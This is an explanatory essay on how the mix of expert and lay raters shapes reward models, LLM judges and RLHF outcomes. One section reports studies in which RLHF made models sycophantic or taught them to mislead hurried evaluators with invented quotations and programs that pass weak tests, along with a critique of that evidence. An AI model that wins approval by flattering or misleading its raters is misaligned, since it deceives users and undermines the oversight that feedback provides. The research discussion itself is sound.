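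A fuller experiment would collect questions from both physicians and patients, have the same models answer all of them, and ask members of both groups to judge every answer. This would show whether the ranking depends on who asks the questions, who judges the answers, or both. It would also reveal whether physicians and patients differ more over some questions than others, which a single overall ranking cannot show.

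## What a reward model learns from a mixed pool of raters

When researchers rank finished models, the opposite choices of experts and lay raters can largely cancel out. This helps a reward model less because the model scores every answer the assistant writes in training. If physicians and patients disagree about warm, wordy replies, its scores for those replies have to fall between the two groups' preferences.

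### One score for two tastes

In the study of literary excerpts by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, writers chose the prompted AI excerpt over the human one 27% of the time, and general readers chose it 57% of the time. Suppose a developer mixes labels from both groups and keeps no record of who gave which. If a share e of the labels comes from writers, the chance that a label favors the AI excerpt is

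p = 0.27e + 0.57(1 − e)

Turning the Bradley–Terry formula around gives the score gap that a reward model would learn from those labels, ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Labels from writers | Labels favoring the AI excerpt | Score gap (above 0 favors AI) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | +0.28 |
| 10% | 54% | +0.16 |
| 23% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 42% | −0.32 |
| All | 27% | −0.99 |

The reward model scores the AI excerpt higher when writers supply fewer than about 23% of the labels, and the human excerpt higher when they supply more. At about 23%, it scores the two equally, even though both groups of raters have a preference.

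A group's influence on the reward model depends on its share of the labels, not its share of the raters. If a quarter of the raters are writers but each general reader labels twice as many pairs, the writers supply only 14% of the labels and the reward model scores the AI excerpt higher. Experts who work slowly or cost more per hour can easily lose influence this way.

Pooling also gives strong preferences too little weight. In the medicine example, the physician values the terse, correct answer 2 points above the warm one, and the lay rater values the warm answer 1 point above the terse one. If physicians supply 36% of the labels, the terse answer is worth slightly more on average (0.36 × 2 − 0.64 × 1 = 0.08). But it gets only 49% of the labels, so the reward model favors the warm answer, which contains the overdose. A stronger preference only makes a physician more likely to choose the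 terse answer. That chance is already 88% and cannot exceed 100%.

### Why more labels from the same mix do not help

As with the lay raters who missed the overdose, collecting more labels from the same pool only makes the result more precise. If writers supply 10% of the labels, the share favoring the AI excerpt settles at 54% rather than approaching the writers' 27%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes the same point in general terms. A reward model learns the preferences of the population that supplied its labels, so a systematic bias in its scores reflects a bias in the feedback. A developer can change the result only by changing who supplies the labels or how they are combined.

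The calculation assumes that an answer gets the same score whatever the prompt, but real reward models also take the prompt as input. If physicians label all the questions about medicines and lay raters label all the requests for recipes, the reward model can learn a different standard for each. It blends the two groups' standards only where both groups label the same kind of prompt.

The percentages are also averages over many excerpts, and the two groups surely agreed about some of them. These averages come from comparing AI text with human text, whereas most preference pairs contain two AI answers. So the example shows how the mix of raters can reverse a preference, but the tipping point in a real dataset could be far from 23%.

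### Firm scores where raters are split

The formula implies that a reward model should give nearly equal scores to two answers that divide raters evenly. To check whether reward models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained models on each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and tested them on 500 unseen pairs. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five raters, whose preferences conflicted on 24% of the pairs.

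One of their measures is, roughly, how often a reward model gives a smaller score gap to a pair that split the raters than to a pair on which they agreed. A model whose score gaps reliably reflected disagreement would score close to 1, and guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley–Terry reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so the size of the gap was not useful for telling whether people had agreed.

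Developers often reduce several raters' labels to a majority vote before training, which discards the minority's view. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained the models on every rater's label. This lowered the MultiPref model's confidence overall. On pairs where raters agreed, the average probability it gave to the answer it scored higher fell from 79% to 67%. Its probabilities still did not distinguish pairs where raters disagreed from pairs where they agreed.

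A likely reason is that a reward model has to score the answers in new pairs from features of the text. If the more detailed answer usually wins, the model learns to score detail highly, even on a pair where half the raters find the detail tiresome. A single score can represent how much people like an answer on average, but not how much they disagree.

Majority voting can also strengthen a slight preference. When writers provide 10% of the labels, a single label favors the AI excerpt 54% of the time, but the majority of five randomly chosen labels favors it 57% of the time. The learned gap almost doubles, from 0.16 to 0.30, even though the raters' opinions are the same.

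LLM judges, language models that developers use in place of human raters, were just as decisive. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner for 73% of the pairs on which people agreed and 74% of those on which they disagreed. When raters disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge chose the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. On ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several possible meanings and 6.9 to those that asked the user which one they meant. An assistant designed to ask such questions would therefore score lower.

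### Whose judgment LLM judges echo

When developers use LLM judges to label preference pairs, the judges' standards can pass into new models. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested whether those standards are closer to lay raters' or to specialists'. The researchers wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 answer each one. In each field, ten specialists (registered dietitians or clinical psychologists), ten lay raters and GPT-4 then chose the better answer to each question.

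| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and lay raters | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 and specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |

Telling GPT-4 to act as a dietitian or psychologist raised its agreement with the specialists by 4 points in each field and lowered its agreement with lay raters by 4.

These gaps may rest on very few questions. All of GPT-4's overall agreement figures are multiples of 4%, as they would be if it gave one verdict on each of 25 questions. If so, the difference between 64% and 80% comes from four questions, and the effect of the expert role comes from one. Szymanski and colleagues report a significant difference between lay raters and specialists (p < 0.0001), but that seems to require counting each person's choice separately, even though ten people's choices about the same two answers are not ten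 independent tests of the judge.

The written reasons make the pattern more believable. Specialists objected to answers that misdescribed carbohydrates, recommended a ketogenic diet to someone with diabetes, or suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and mostly repeated details from the answers. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the specialists often wanted short answers that would not overwhelm a client. In these respects it resembled the lay raters who miss errors and judge by visible signs of quality.

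Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 learned lay preferences because lay raters supplied most of its human feedback. They did not test this, and the ordinary web text that language models first train on could have the same effect.

Two other studies suggest the same thing. In Jha's analysis of MultiPref, three LLM judges agreed with crowd workers slightly more often than with experts. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments on legal judgment with language models in place of people. Lay people tend to think that a hidden fee in a contract is unfair but still enforceable. The models' answers showed the same pattern, and their judgments of contracts were closer to ordinary consumers' than to legal professionals'. However, Arbel studied views of the law, not ratings of AI answers.

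### Newer judges

GPT-4 is an old model, and later tests have had more mixed results. In the largest, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 real clinical questions, mostly within their own specialties. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, an AI tool built for clinicians. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

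The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but ordered the other systems differently. The four systems form six pairs. Averaged over five qualities such as accuracy and completeness, Gemini ordered 4.4 of the pairs the same way as the physicians, Claude 3.8 and GPT-5.5 2.4. Random guessing would average 3. The physicians ranked GPT-5.5's answers last on every quality, but GPT-5.5 judged them notably more favorably.

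Some of this disagreement is unimportant. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equal for accuracy, so a judge that swapped them made no real mistake. GPT-5.5 may have come last partly because the physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and complete, and its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. The study also had a commercial connection, since OpenEvidence agreed to the plan for collecting the data and sent out the surveys. Feng and colleagues included no lay raters, so their results show that the judges differed from specialists, but not that the judges resembled lay people.

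AI judges seem to be improving in some fields. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a study of website and app design, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of expert raters at a κ of 0.48, and the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. The experts agreed with each other at 0.72. GPT-5.4 had started at 0.40 because it approved too much, and one added sentence telling it to be conservative raised this to 0.48. Its low initial agreement was therefore partly due to a low acceptance threshold, which is easier to correct than missing knowledge.

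*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts judging each pair. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other only 58% of the time. With only ten pairs, the interval around the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. When experts barely agree, a judge that tends to pick the majority's choice can easily match them more often than they match each other.

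In law, agreement between language models and experts also varies. Four legal experts checked an LLM judge's scores of 50 appeal judgments for *AppellateGen* (2026), and the correlations ranged from 0.45 for consistency with the facts to 0.77 for consistency of the verdict. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), several smaller models reached only fair agreement with one legal expert on 30 documents and often contradicted each other about the same document.

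*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) found that a small OpenAI model, used as a judge, agreed with volunteers about which answer was more helpful roughly as often as the volunteers agreed with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model judging arguments agreed with the majority of 288 online participants 72% of the time. None of these 2026 studies had lay raters and specialists rate the same answers, so the claim that model judges agree more with lay people than with specialists still depends mainly on Szymanski and colleagues' 50 questions and Jha's analysis.

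Asking several judges does not necessarily help. When Feng and colleagues combined their three judges, the panel put only 2.8 of the six pairs in the physicians' order, fewer than Gemini or Claude did alone. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) offers a possible explanation. If judges respond to the same features of a text, a second judge mostly repeats the first one's mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 89% of the time on whether an article supported a summary of it, while human raters agreed 73% of the time. But a dedicated model trained on human judgments of such summaries predicted people's verdicts better than either Gemini or GPT-5 did.

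### Training on professionals' edits

Reward models can learn professional standards if professionals supply the data. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used 1,282 paragraphs drafted by language models and edited by trained writers, who cut clichés, needless explanation and overwrought phrases. Each edit implies a preference for the edited paragraph over the draft. The writers also scored both versions from 1 to 10. The researchers trained a small reward model on 1,000 of these examples to pick the better paragraph and predict the scores.

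They tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets. Experts judged the comparisons in four of the datasets, and Arena's visitors judged those in the fifth. The table shows how often each system's choice matched the human verdict. The middle column excludes a dataset that compares human writing with AI imitations.

| System | Average of all five datasets | Average without the human-versus-AI dataset | Arena votes only |
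|---|---|---|---|
| New reward model | 74% | 68% | 51% |
| Pangram, a detector of AI text | 65% | 56% | 48% |
| o3, as a judge | 64% | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 60% | 53% | 56% |
| o1, as a judge | 52% | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 41% | 49% | 55% |

Skywork agrees with the reference answers 93% of the time on RewardBench, a common reward-model test that emphasizes safety, facts and following instructions, but this accuracy did not transfer well to judging prose.

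The new model's lead is less impressive than it looks in the first column, which includes the human-versus-AI dataset. Without that dataset, its lead over o3 falls from 10 points to about 4. The human text is apparently always the right answer there, since Pangram got every pair right without judging quality. The new model scored 99.8% on that dataset and GPT-4o scored 7.5%.

GPT-4o agreed with the experts on only 38% of the pairs drawn from the editing data, while choosing at random would have matched them on about 50%. It therefore systematically preferred the text the experts rated lower. It may have learned this preference from lay feedback, or it may favor text that resembles its own.

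The new model predicted Arena's votes no better than chance. This fits the idea that professional writers and Arena's visitors reward different things, but no system exceeded 60% accuracy on those votes, so many of them may be hard to predict. A developer who replaced a general reward model with this one would probably please writers more, but might not please other users.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu also tested the reward model on new text. They had language models write 100 drafts and 20 edited versions of each, and the reward model picked the best version. Nine professional writers ranked that version against the draft and a randomly chosen edit, and the reward model's pick had the best average rank. Overall, the writers agreed with the reward model in 66% of comparisons. Agreement was only 55% when its scores were within half a point, but rose to 80% when they were more than 3 points apart.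 Unlike in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a developer could therefore use the gap between scores as some indication of how much to trust the model's preference.

An agreement rate of 66% may be close to the most any reward model could achieve, because in the study of literary excerpts, two writers judging the same pair agreed about 70% of the time. That study used different texts, so the comparison is rough.

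A later test suggests that the difficulty is general. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from a team at ByteDance, collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The researchers removed texts with errors and pairs with large differences in length, so that the remaining pairs differed mostly in style, originality and feeling. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training had scored the texts. Standard reward models agreed with them 53% of the time, and LLM judges 54%.

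One of the three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing reached 82% in English and 73% in Chinese. The other two scored between 50% and 63%, but the paper's summary gives the 82% as if it described all such models. Two of the four standard models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, though leaving out one of the duplicates would barely change the average.

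### What optimization adds

So far the reward model has only scored answers. Training the assistant to raise those scores can turn a slight preference into a habit.

Suppose an assistant writes half its stories in the prompted AI style and half in a plainer one, and that the reward model's scores depend only on the style. Shapira and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, which in this case multiplies the odds of the AI style by exp(k × gap). Here k is the strength of the optimization, and it grows as the developer relaxes the penalty for moving away from the original model. With the score gaps from the pooled labels, the share of stories in the AI style becomes:

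| Strength of optimization (k) | Writers gave 10% of labels | Writers gave 50% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 42% |
| 5 | 69% | 17% |
| 10 | 83% | 4% |

At a strength of 1, the assistant uses the AI style as often as raters chose it. At a strength of 10, a pool that favored the style by 54 to 46 produces an assistant that uses it in five stories out of six. Another common method, best-of-N sampling, has the assistant write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the stories differed only in style, the best of four would be in the AI style 94% of the time, even if that style scored only slightly higher, because the plain style would win only when all four stories were plain.

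Real answers differ in many ways at once. Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait becomes more common whenever the original model's answers that have it tend to earn higher rewards. With weak optimization, this depends on the average scores. Stronger optimization gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few answers with unusually high scores can spread a trait even if most answers with that trait score poorly. The original model must also already produce the trait. If the assistant had used the AI style in only 1% of its stories, a strength of 10 would have raised that to only about 5%.

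The researchers' main concern is sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. If raters reward agreement, perhaps because they share the belief or don't know it is false, the reward model will too, and optimizing for its scores will increase sycophancy. In the researchers' experiments with several models and datasets, reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and which one scored higher predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. The theory describes training that reaches its ideal end point, so it predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

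### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

Optimization might also lead a model to win approval in ways that were rare in the original data. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. People then had 3 minutes to judge whether a story answer was correct, or 10 minutes to judge a program. The 35 story evaluators were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and the 10 program evaluators were students who knew the programming language.

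The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong output before and after RLHF. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted only questions that both versions of a model got wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

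The first and third rows show rises of 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points. Evaluators approved more of the models' output overall, but the models' accuracy hardly improved. After training, the story model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote for them. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they had not become lazier.

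Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the reward models for the story questions never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the story's opening, which in roughly 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. That model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not tell whether an answer was correct, so it could only reward persuasive arguments. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

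Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the reward model trained on Arena votes, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. They also gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the original pattern.

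The original study's lead author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model was not given the story because human judges in earlier research had not had it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. They do not dispute the general risk, and they note that optimizing for user feedback has misled people in real products, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary RLHF with hired raters misleads people.

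The reward model in the first experiment had no way to check an answer, so training improved only the qualities it could detect. This flaw makes the experiment resemble an extreme case of the lay rater who cannot spot the overdose. The repeat suggests that a reward model trained on labels from Arena's visitors, rather than experts, can sometimes recognize correct answers if it has the text it needs. That is encouraging for questions whose answers are in that text, but checking a dose that appears nowhere in the conversation would still require outside knowledge.

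Neither study compared expert evaluators with lay ones. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human part of the experiment, the programming task, or the version with the task-specific reward model. They therefore could not show whether hurried evaluators would still approve more wrong answers after training with the errors fixed.

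## Whose judgment should count, and how to combine raters

A developer that collects labels from different kinds of people has to decide whose choices the reward model should follow. Pooling the labels is also a decision, because it gives the most influence to whoever supplies the most labels. Some researchers would defer to experts and others to users. Still others doubt that people who want different things should share a single ranking.

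### The case for experts

Experts can see consequences that users miss. In the medicine example, a patient who prefers the warm answer does not want to take a double dose, so following that choice fails the patient by their own standards. Other consequences take time to appear. Users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update in short tests, while some of OpenAI's experienced testers felt it was slightly off.

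Asking more users does not solve this problem. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But the lay raters who miss the overdose pick the correct answer only 27% of the time, so a majority of 101 of them would almost never pick it. A majority of three physicians who are each right 88% of the time would pick it 96% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) note in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that people often use the theorem to defend public decision-making, but that it can also support decisions by a panel of experts.

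However, experts often disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. All three used the same scoring guide, which covered eight qualities. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most want clear guidance.

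In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their scores. The researchers describe three outlooks, one that gives the most weight to immediate safety, one to keeping the person engaged, and one to the person's culture. Three raters are too few to show how common each outlook is, and one unusual rater could have lowered the agreement considerably. Some of the disagreement may also have been about strictness, since the gaps between raters reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale. But if the interviews reflect how the psychiatrists really judged, a developer who hires one of them is also choosing that psychiatrist's clinical philosophy.

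### The case for users

The model is for its users, who know things about their own lives that experts don't. Experts may also value qualities that users don't need. For example, a software engineer may reward code that is easy to extend when the user only wants to run it once.

Steingrüber and Baum discuss a second argument, about legitimacy. Reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove which are correct, so experts who choose an assistant's values may be imposing their own on everyone else. The experts in question are specialists in ethics and other norms, so the argument has little bearing on whether a dose is right. Its supporters would also have to show that an assistant's behavior can coerce its users. That seems hard to show if users can easily switch to another assistant, and easier if one company controls the market.

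Users can choose against their own interests, though, and they are not the only people a model affects. Someone who asks how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems might be happy with a complete answer, but that answer could endanger people living nearby. Developers also hear mainly from users who choose to give feedback. A random sample would be fairer, but a small one can still miss whole groups. If a group makes up 5% of users, a random sample of 40 people will include nobody from it about 13% of the time.

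### The case against a single ranking

If 60% of users want short answers and 40% want detailed ones, an assistant that always gives short answers needlessly fails the other 40%. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even training methods that account for different groups can select one target from several acceptable ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the goal of aligning one powerful system with the combined preferences of humanity. It proposes many systems, each following norms that people have agreed on for that system. People who disagree about politics might still agree on how a pharmacy's assistant should behave.

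This position is weakest when differences between users should not change the answer. For example, people who prefer different tones still need the same drug dose. An assistant that adapts to everything its user prefers could also become sycophantic, confirming a false belief for one person and the opposite belief for another. Even with many systems, somebody has to choose the default behavior for new users and decide how much users can change it.

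### Fact, taste and value

Each position fits some questions better than others. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that a rater can play. A rater can extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to examine, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or exercise authority as a representative of the public. Coyne suggests a role for each kind of question:

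| Question | Whose judgment to use |
|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | People with the relevant knowledge, as evidence |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | A representative sample, as evidence of the community's standards |
| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | The developer, perhaps with evidence of what customers like |
| Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | A randomly chosen, representative group, with authority to decide |

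A rater's role also determines how a developer should check the work. Agreement between raters is a useful check when they are judging whether a dose is correct, because there is one right answer. It doesn't work well for offensiveness, because removing the people who disagree would hide what the developer wanted to measure. A developer that wants the public to decide cannot screen raters for agreement with its own staff, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

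Coyne's last two suggestions are debatable. Coyne gives developers a say over style partly because the product is theirs, but each user could choose the assistant's style instead. In the election example, a representative group could reasonably set the policy on whether the assistant discusses who won, but its vote should not change the assistant's account of the result, which is a matter of fact.

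A single preference pair often mixes all these questions. In the medicine example, the dose is a matter of fact, the warmth is a matter of taste, and whether a curt reply does more harm than a small error is partly a question of value. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments on each quality, but acknowledges that someone must still decide how much each quality counts. For some qualities, judging them in order can avoid that decision. If a pharmacist first removes every answer with a wrong dose, patients can choose among the rest without trading safety for warmth.

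Steingrüber and Baum describe other ways to combine the judgments of experts and the public. The two groups could decide different kinds of cases, or the public could list the considerations that matter while experts add missing ones or veto bad ones. Coyne also discusses Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group, which might be chosen because it is representative, writes principles for a language model to apply. This lets the public decide questions of value without judging thousands of answers.

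### Asking the most reliable rater

For questions of fact, an obvious method is to send each question to the person most likely to answer it correctly. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested an early version of this idea in a simulation. They replaced a rater's single β with a function that depends on the pair:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β_i(A, B) × (r_A − r_B)))

Here β_i(A, B) is rater i's reliability on the pair (A, B). It is highest at the center of the rater's specialty and falls with distance from it.

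In the experiment, four simulated teachers compared short clips of a program's behavior in two virtual tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk. The program learned a reward model from their choices and trained on it. No people or language models were involved. The table shows the average final reward and standard deviation over five runs.

| Who answered the questions | Pole balancing | Walking |
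|---|---|---|
| A random teacher | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| The most reliable teacher for each question | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| The most reliable teacher, with questions chosen to suit | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

In the last row, the program favored questions that compared similar clips, which were more likely to fall within one teacher's specialty, and questions for which its reward model's predictions were uncertain. Choosing the most reliable teacher clearly improved results for walking. For pole balancing, the results varied so much that a difference of 360 over five runs could be due to chance. The program also had access to every teacher's β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would be impossible with real people.

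*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to include the cost of asking. At each step, the program decides whether to act on the information it has or ask for another answer, and whom to ask. The paper also shows how to estimate β from raters' choices. In simulations, choosing the rater worked better than getting a random one. But one of the three simulated raters answered at random and another almost at random, so there was unusually much to gain from choosing.

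Freedman and colleagues also point out that a less reliable rater can sometimes be more informative. A physician who never errs always rejects the worse answer, whether its fault is trivial or deadly. A physician with a β of 0.5 rejects it 62% of the time when the gap is 1 point and 92% of the time when it is 5, so repeated choices reveal the size of the gap. But β can't be too low. With the paper's example value of 0.01, telling a 3-point gap from a 1-point gap would take tens of thousands of answers.

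### How reliability weights can silence a group

Daniels-Koch and Freedman use a formula in which β varies by rater but r does not. They therefore assume that all raters have the same true preferences and differ only in how well their choices reflect them. Freedman and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and leave differences in values to other research.

Suppose 70 of 100 careful readers prefer plain prose, the other 30 prefer ornate prose, and each picks their preferred style 90% of the time. Plain prose then gets 66% of the labels. A method that assumes one true preference will treat plain prose as the right answer and estimate that the first group is 90% accurate and the second 10%. If researchers then collect labels only from the readers rated more accurate, plain prose gets 90% of the labels, and the score gap that a reward model learns rises from 0.66 to 2.20. The second group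 loses all influence even though its members read just as carefully.

Some methods can even count a minority's votes against it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1. If p is the model's estimate of the probability that the true preference matches the recorded label, the chance of seeing that label is

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, 0.5 ignores it, and 0 reverses it. Reversal makes sense for a rater who misread the scale, or for lay raters who systematically pick the overdose. But if the method gave the second group's labels a weight near 0, it would count that group's votes for ornate prose as votes for plain prose.

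*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a milder approach. The method gives more weight to raters judged reliable and reduces the influence of any comparison on which they disagree. It doesn't discard any group's ratings entirely, but the model learns little from disputed questions, so it is likely to keep its earlier behavior on them, even if nobody chose that behavior.

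Estimating reliability from agreement can also give experts too little weight. Suppose 30 physicians and 70 lay raters judge the medicine example. The correct answer gets only 45% of the votes, so a method that treats the majority answer as correct would estimate the lay raters' accuracy at 73% and the physicians' at 12%. A developer can avoid this by estimating reliability from questions with known answers, such as ones where a pharmacist has changed the dose. Questions of taste have no known answers, so a developer should not use reliability weights to decide whose taste counts.

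### Rubrics for specific behaviors

A developer can also ask raters about particular behaviors instead of which answer is better overall. Coyne cites DeepMind researchers who asked raters in 2022 whether an answer broke specific rules, such as bans on threatening statements or financial advice. This separates disagreement about what an answer does from disagreement about whether that behavior is good. For example, counselors could mark whether a reply endorses a user's guess about a friend's motives, and users could say whether they want that kind of support.

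A rubric works less well when its terms require judgment. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues shared a guide and still disagreed, partly because they had different views of what good care is. Lay raters with a checklist also missed many instances of endorsement that trained raters found.

### Scores that depend on the user

If people differ in taste or values, a reward model can try to predict each person's judgment separately. *PluriHarms* tested this on harmfulness, using 150 prompts that 100 Americans had each scored from 0 to 100. It gave language models scores for 100 of the prompts as examples and had them predict each person's scores for the other 50. GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 25.6 points when it was given the group's average scores, and by 19.5 when it was given the person's own scores. Random guessing was off by 38.6.

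Part of this gain may reflect how strict each person was rather than what they valued. Checking whether the models predicted each person's ranking of the prompts would help separate the two.

Knowing a rater's demographic and psychological traits helped much less. More educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower scores, and people who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ones. But these traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% with combinations of traits, partly because most of the variation was between prompts. A developer that built one reward model for graduates and another for everyone else would therefore miss most of the differences between individuals. Using each person's own scores works better, but few users would rate 100 prompts first.

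Predicting a person's view of harm doesn't settle whether an assistant should act on it. If someone sees nothing wrong with instructions for disabling a reactor's safety systems, predicting that accurately is no reason to provide them. Personal scores are better suited to choices that mainly affect the user, such as length and tone.

Current reward models have trouble picking the most suitable answer even when users say what they want. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers in different styles to each of 1,097 requests, then write new requests that each suited one of the four answers. One new request asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models preferred the suitable answer to an unsuitable one 70% of the time and ranked it first of the four 49% of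 the time, compared with 50% and 25% for guessing. Because language models wrote both the answers and the requests, real users' wishes could be easier or harder to recognize than these.

Coyne also describes jury learning, a 2022 method that models every rater in a dataset and lets the developer choose which groups decide, and in what proportions. For a literary magazine's assistant, the developer might choose a jury of nine writers and three general readers. The developer has to make this choice openly, though the method does not show which jury is right.

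### Rankings that leave room for minorities

Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, offers rules that protect large minorities. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) applies one of these rules to public rankings of AI models. In its example, 60% of users rank six models from a to f, best first, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The standard Bradley–Terry ranking puts a, b and c on top, so users in the 40% who try the top three will find only their least favorite models.

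In a second population, every user's favorite is a, b or c, so a top three of a, b and c suits everyone. Yet both populations produce the same result in every head-to-head contest, so pooled votes can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, a leaderboard's operators have to ask the same person about several pairs.

Under the researchers' criterion, local stability, a ranking fails if, for any k, more than 1/k of users prefer the same lower-ranked model to every model in the top k. In the first population, the ranking fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to the top three models, a, b and c. Moving f into third place fixes the top three, because they then include a model each user favors, either a or f.

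Haghtalab and colleagues propose a method that adds models in rounds. Each round looks for models that suit users dissatisfied with the earlier choices, so a large minority's favorite ranks high. The mathematical guarantee is loose. For a single list of k models, it limits the share of dissatisfied users to about 16/k, which exceeds 100% for a list of ten. The guarantee for a full ranking is even weaker.

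The method did better in simulations based on Arena's votes. The researchers used the top 20 models and simulated a cluster of users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. When users within a cluster were very similar, the Bradley–Terry ranking violated the criterion for the top four and the top five. With more varied users, it failed only for the top five, and with the most varied users it never failed. Two versions of the new method met the criterion every time. The clusters were based on prompt topics rather than real people's tastes, so the simulation can't show how many Arena visitors the current ranking leaves out.

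The method would be difficult to use on a real site, which would have to choose the pairs each visitor sees and collect more comparisons per visitor for a longer list. Many visitors to such sites vote only a few times. Local stability also offers little protection to small groups. If physicians make up 5% of users, a ranking could meet the criterion and still leave their favorite model out of the top 20. The criterion also doesn't account for why users prefer a model. If 40% of users favor a model because it flatters them, it has the same claim to a place in the top three as if they favored it for any other reason. The criterion therefore works best for differences of taste, after someone has checked the facts.

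### What expert labels cost and who supplies them

According to Lambert, a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000, and developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into their final models. Data companies have a limited supply of workers, so developers have to book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead.

Studies of raters give a rough idea of how much more experts can cost. Writers who judged literary excerpts earned $7.50 per comparison, while crowd workers in a study that tracked their reading earned about 30 cents. Expertise explains only part of the gap, because the writers had a different task with longer texts to read. At those rates, 100,000 comparisons would cost $750,000 from the writers and about $30,000 from the crowd workers, before any fee to a data company.

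Sending only some pairs to experts would save most of that money. If 5% of the 100,000 pairs needed an expert, the total would be $66,000. The developer would first have to identify those pairs, and lay raters cannot always do that. Paying for experts is most worthwhile when lay raters all miss the same errors. On questions of taste, the same money may be better spent on hearing from more kinds of people.

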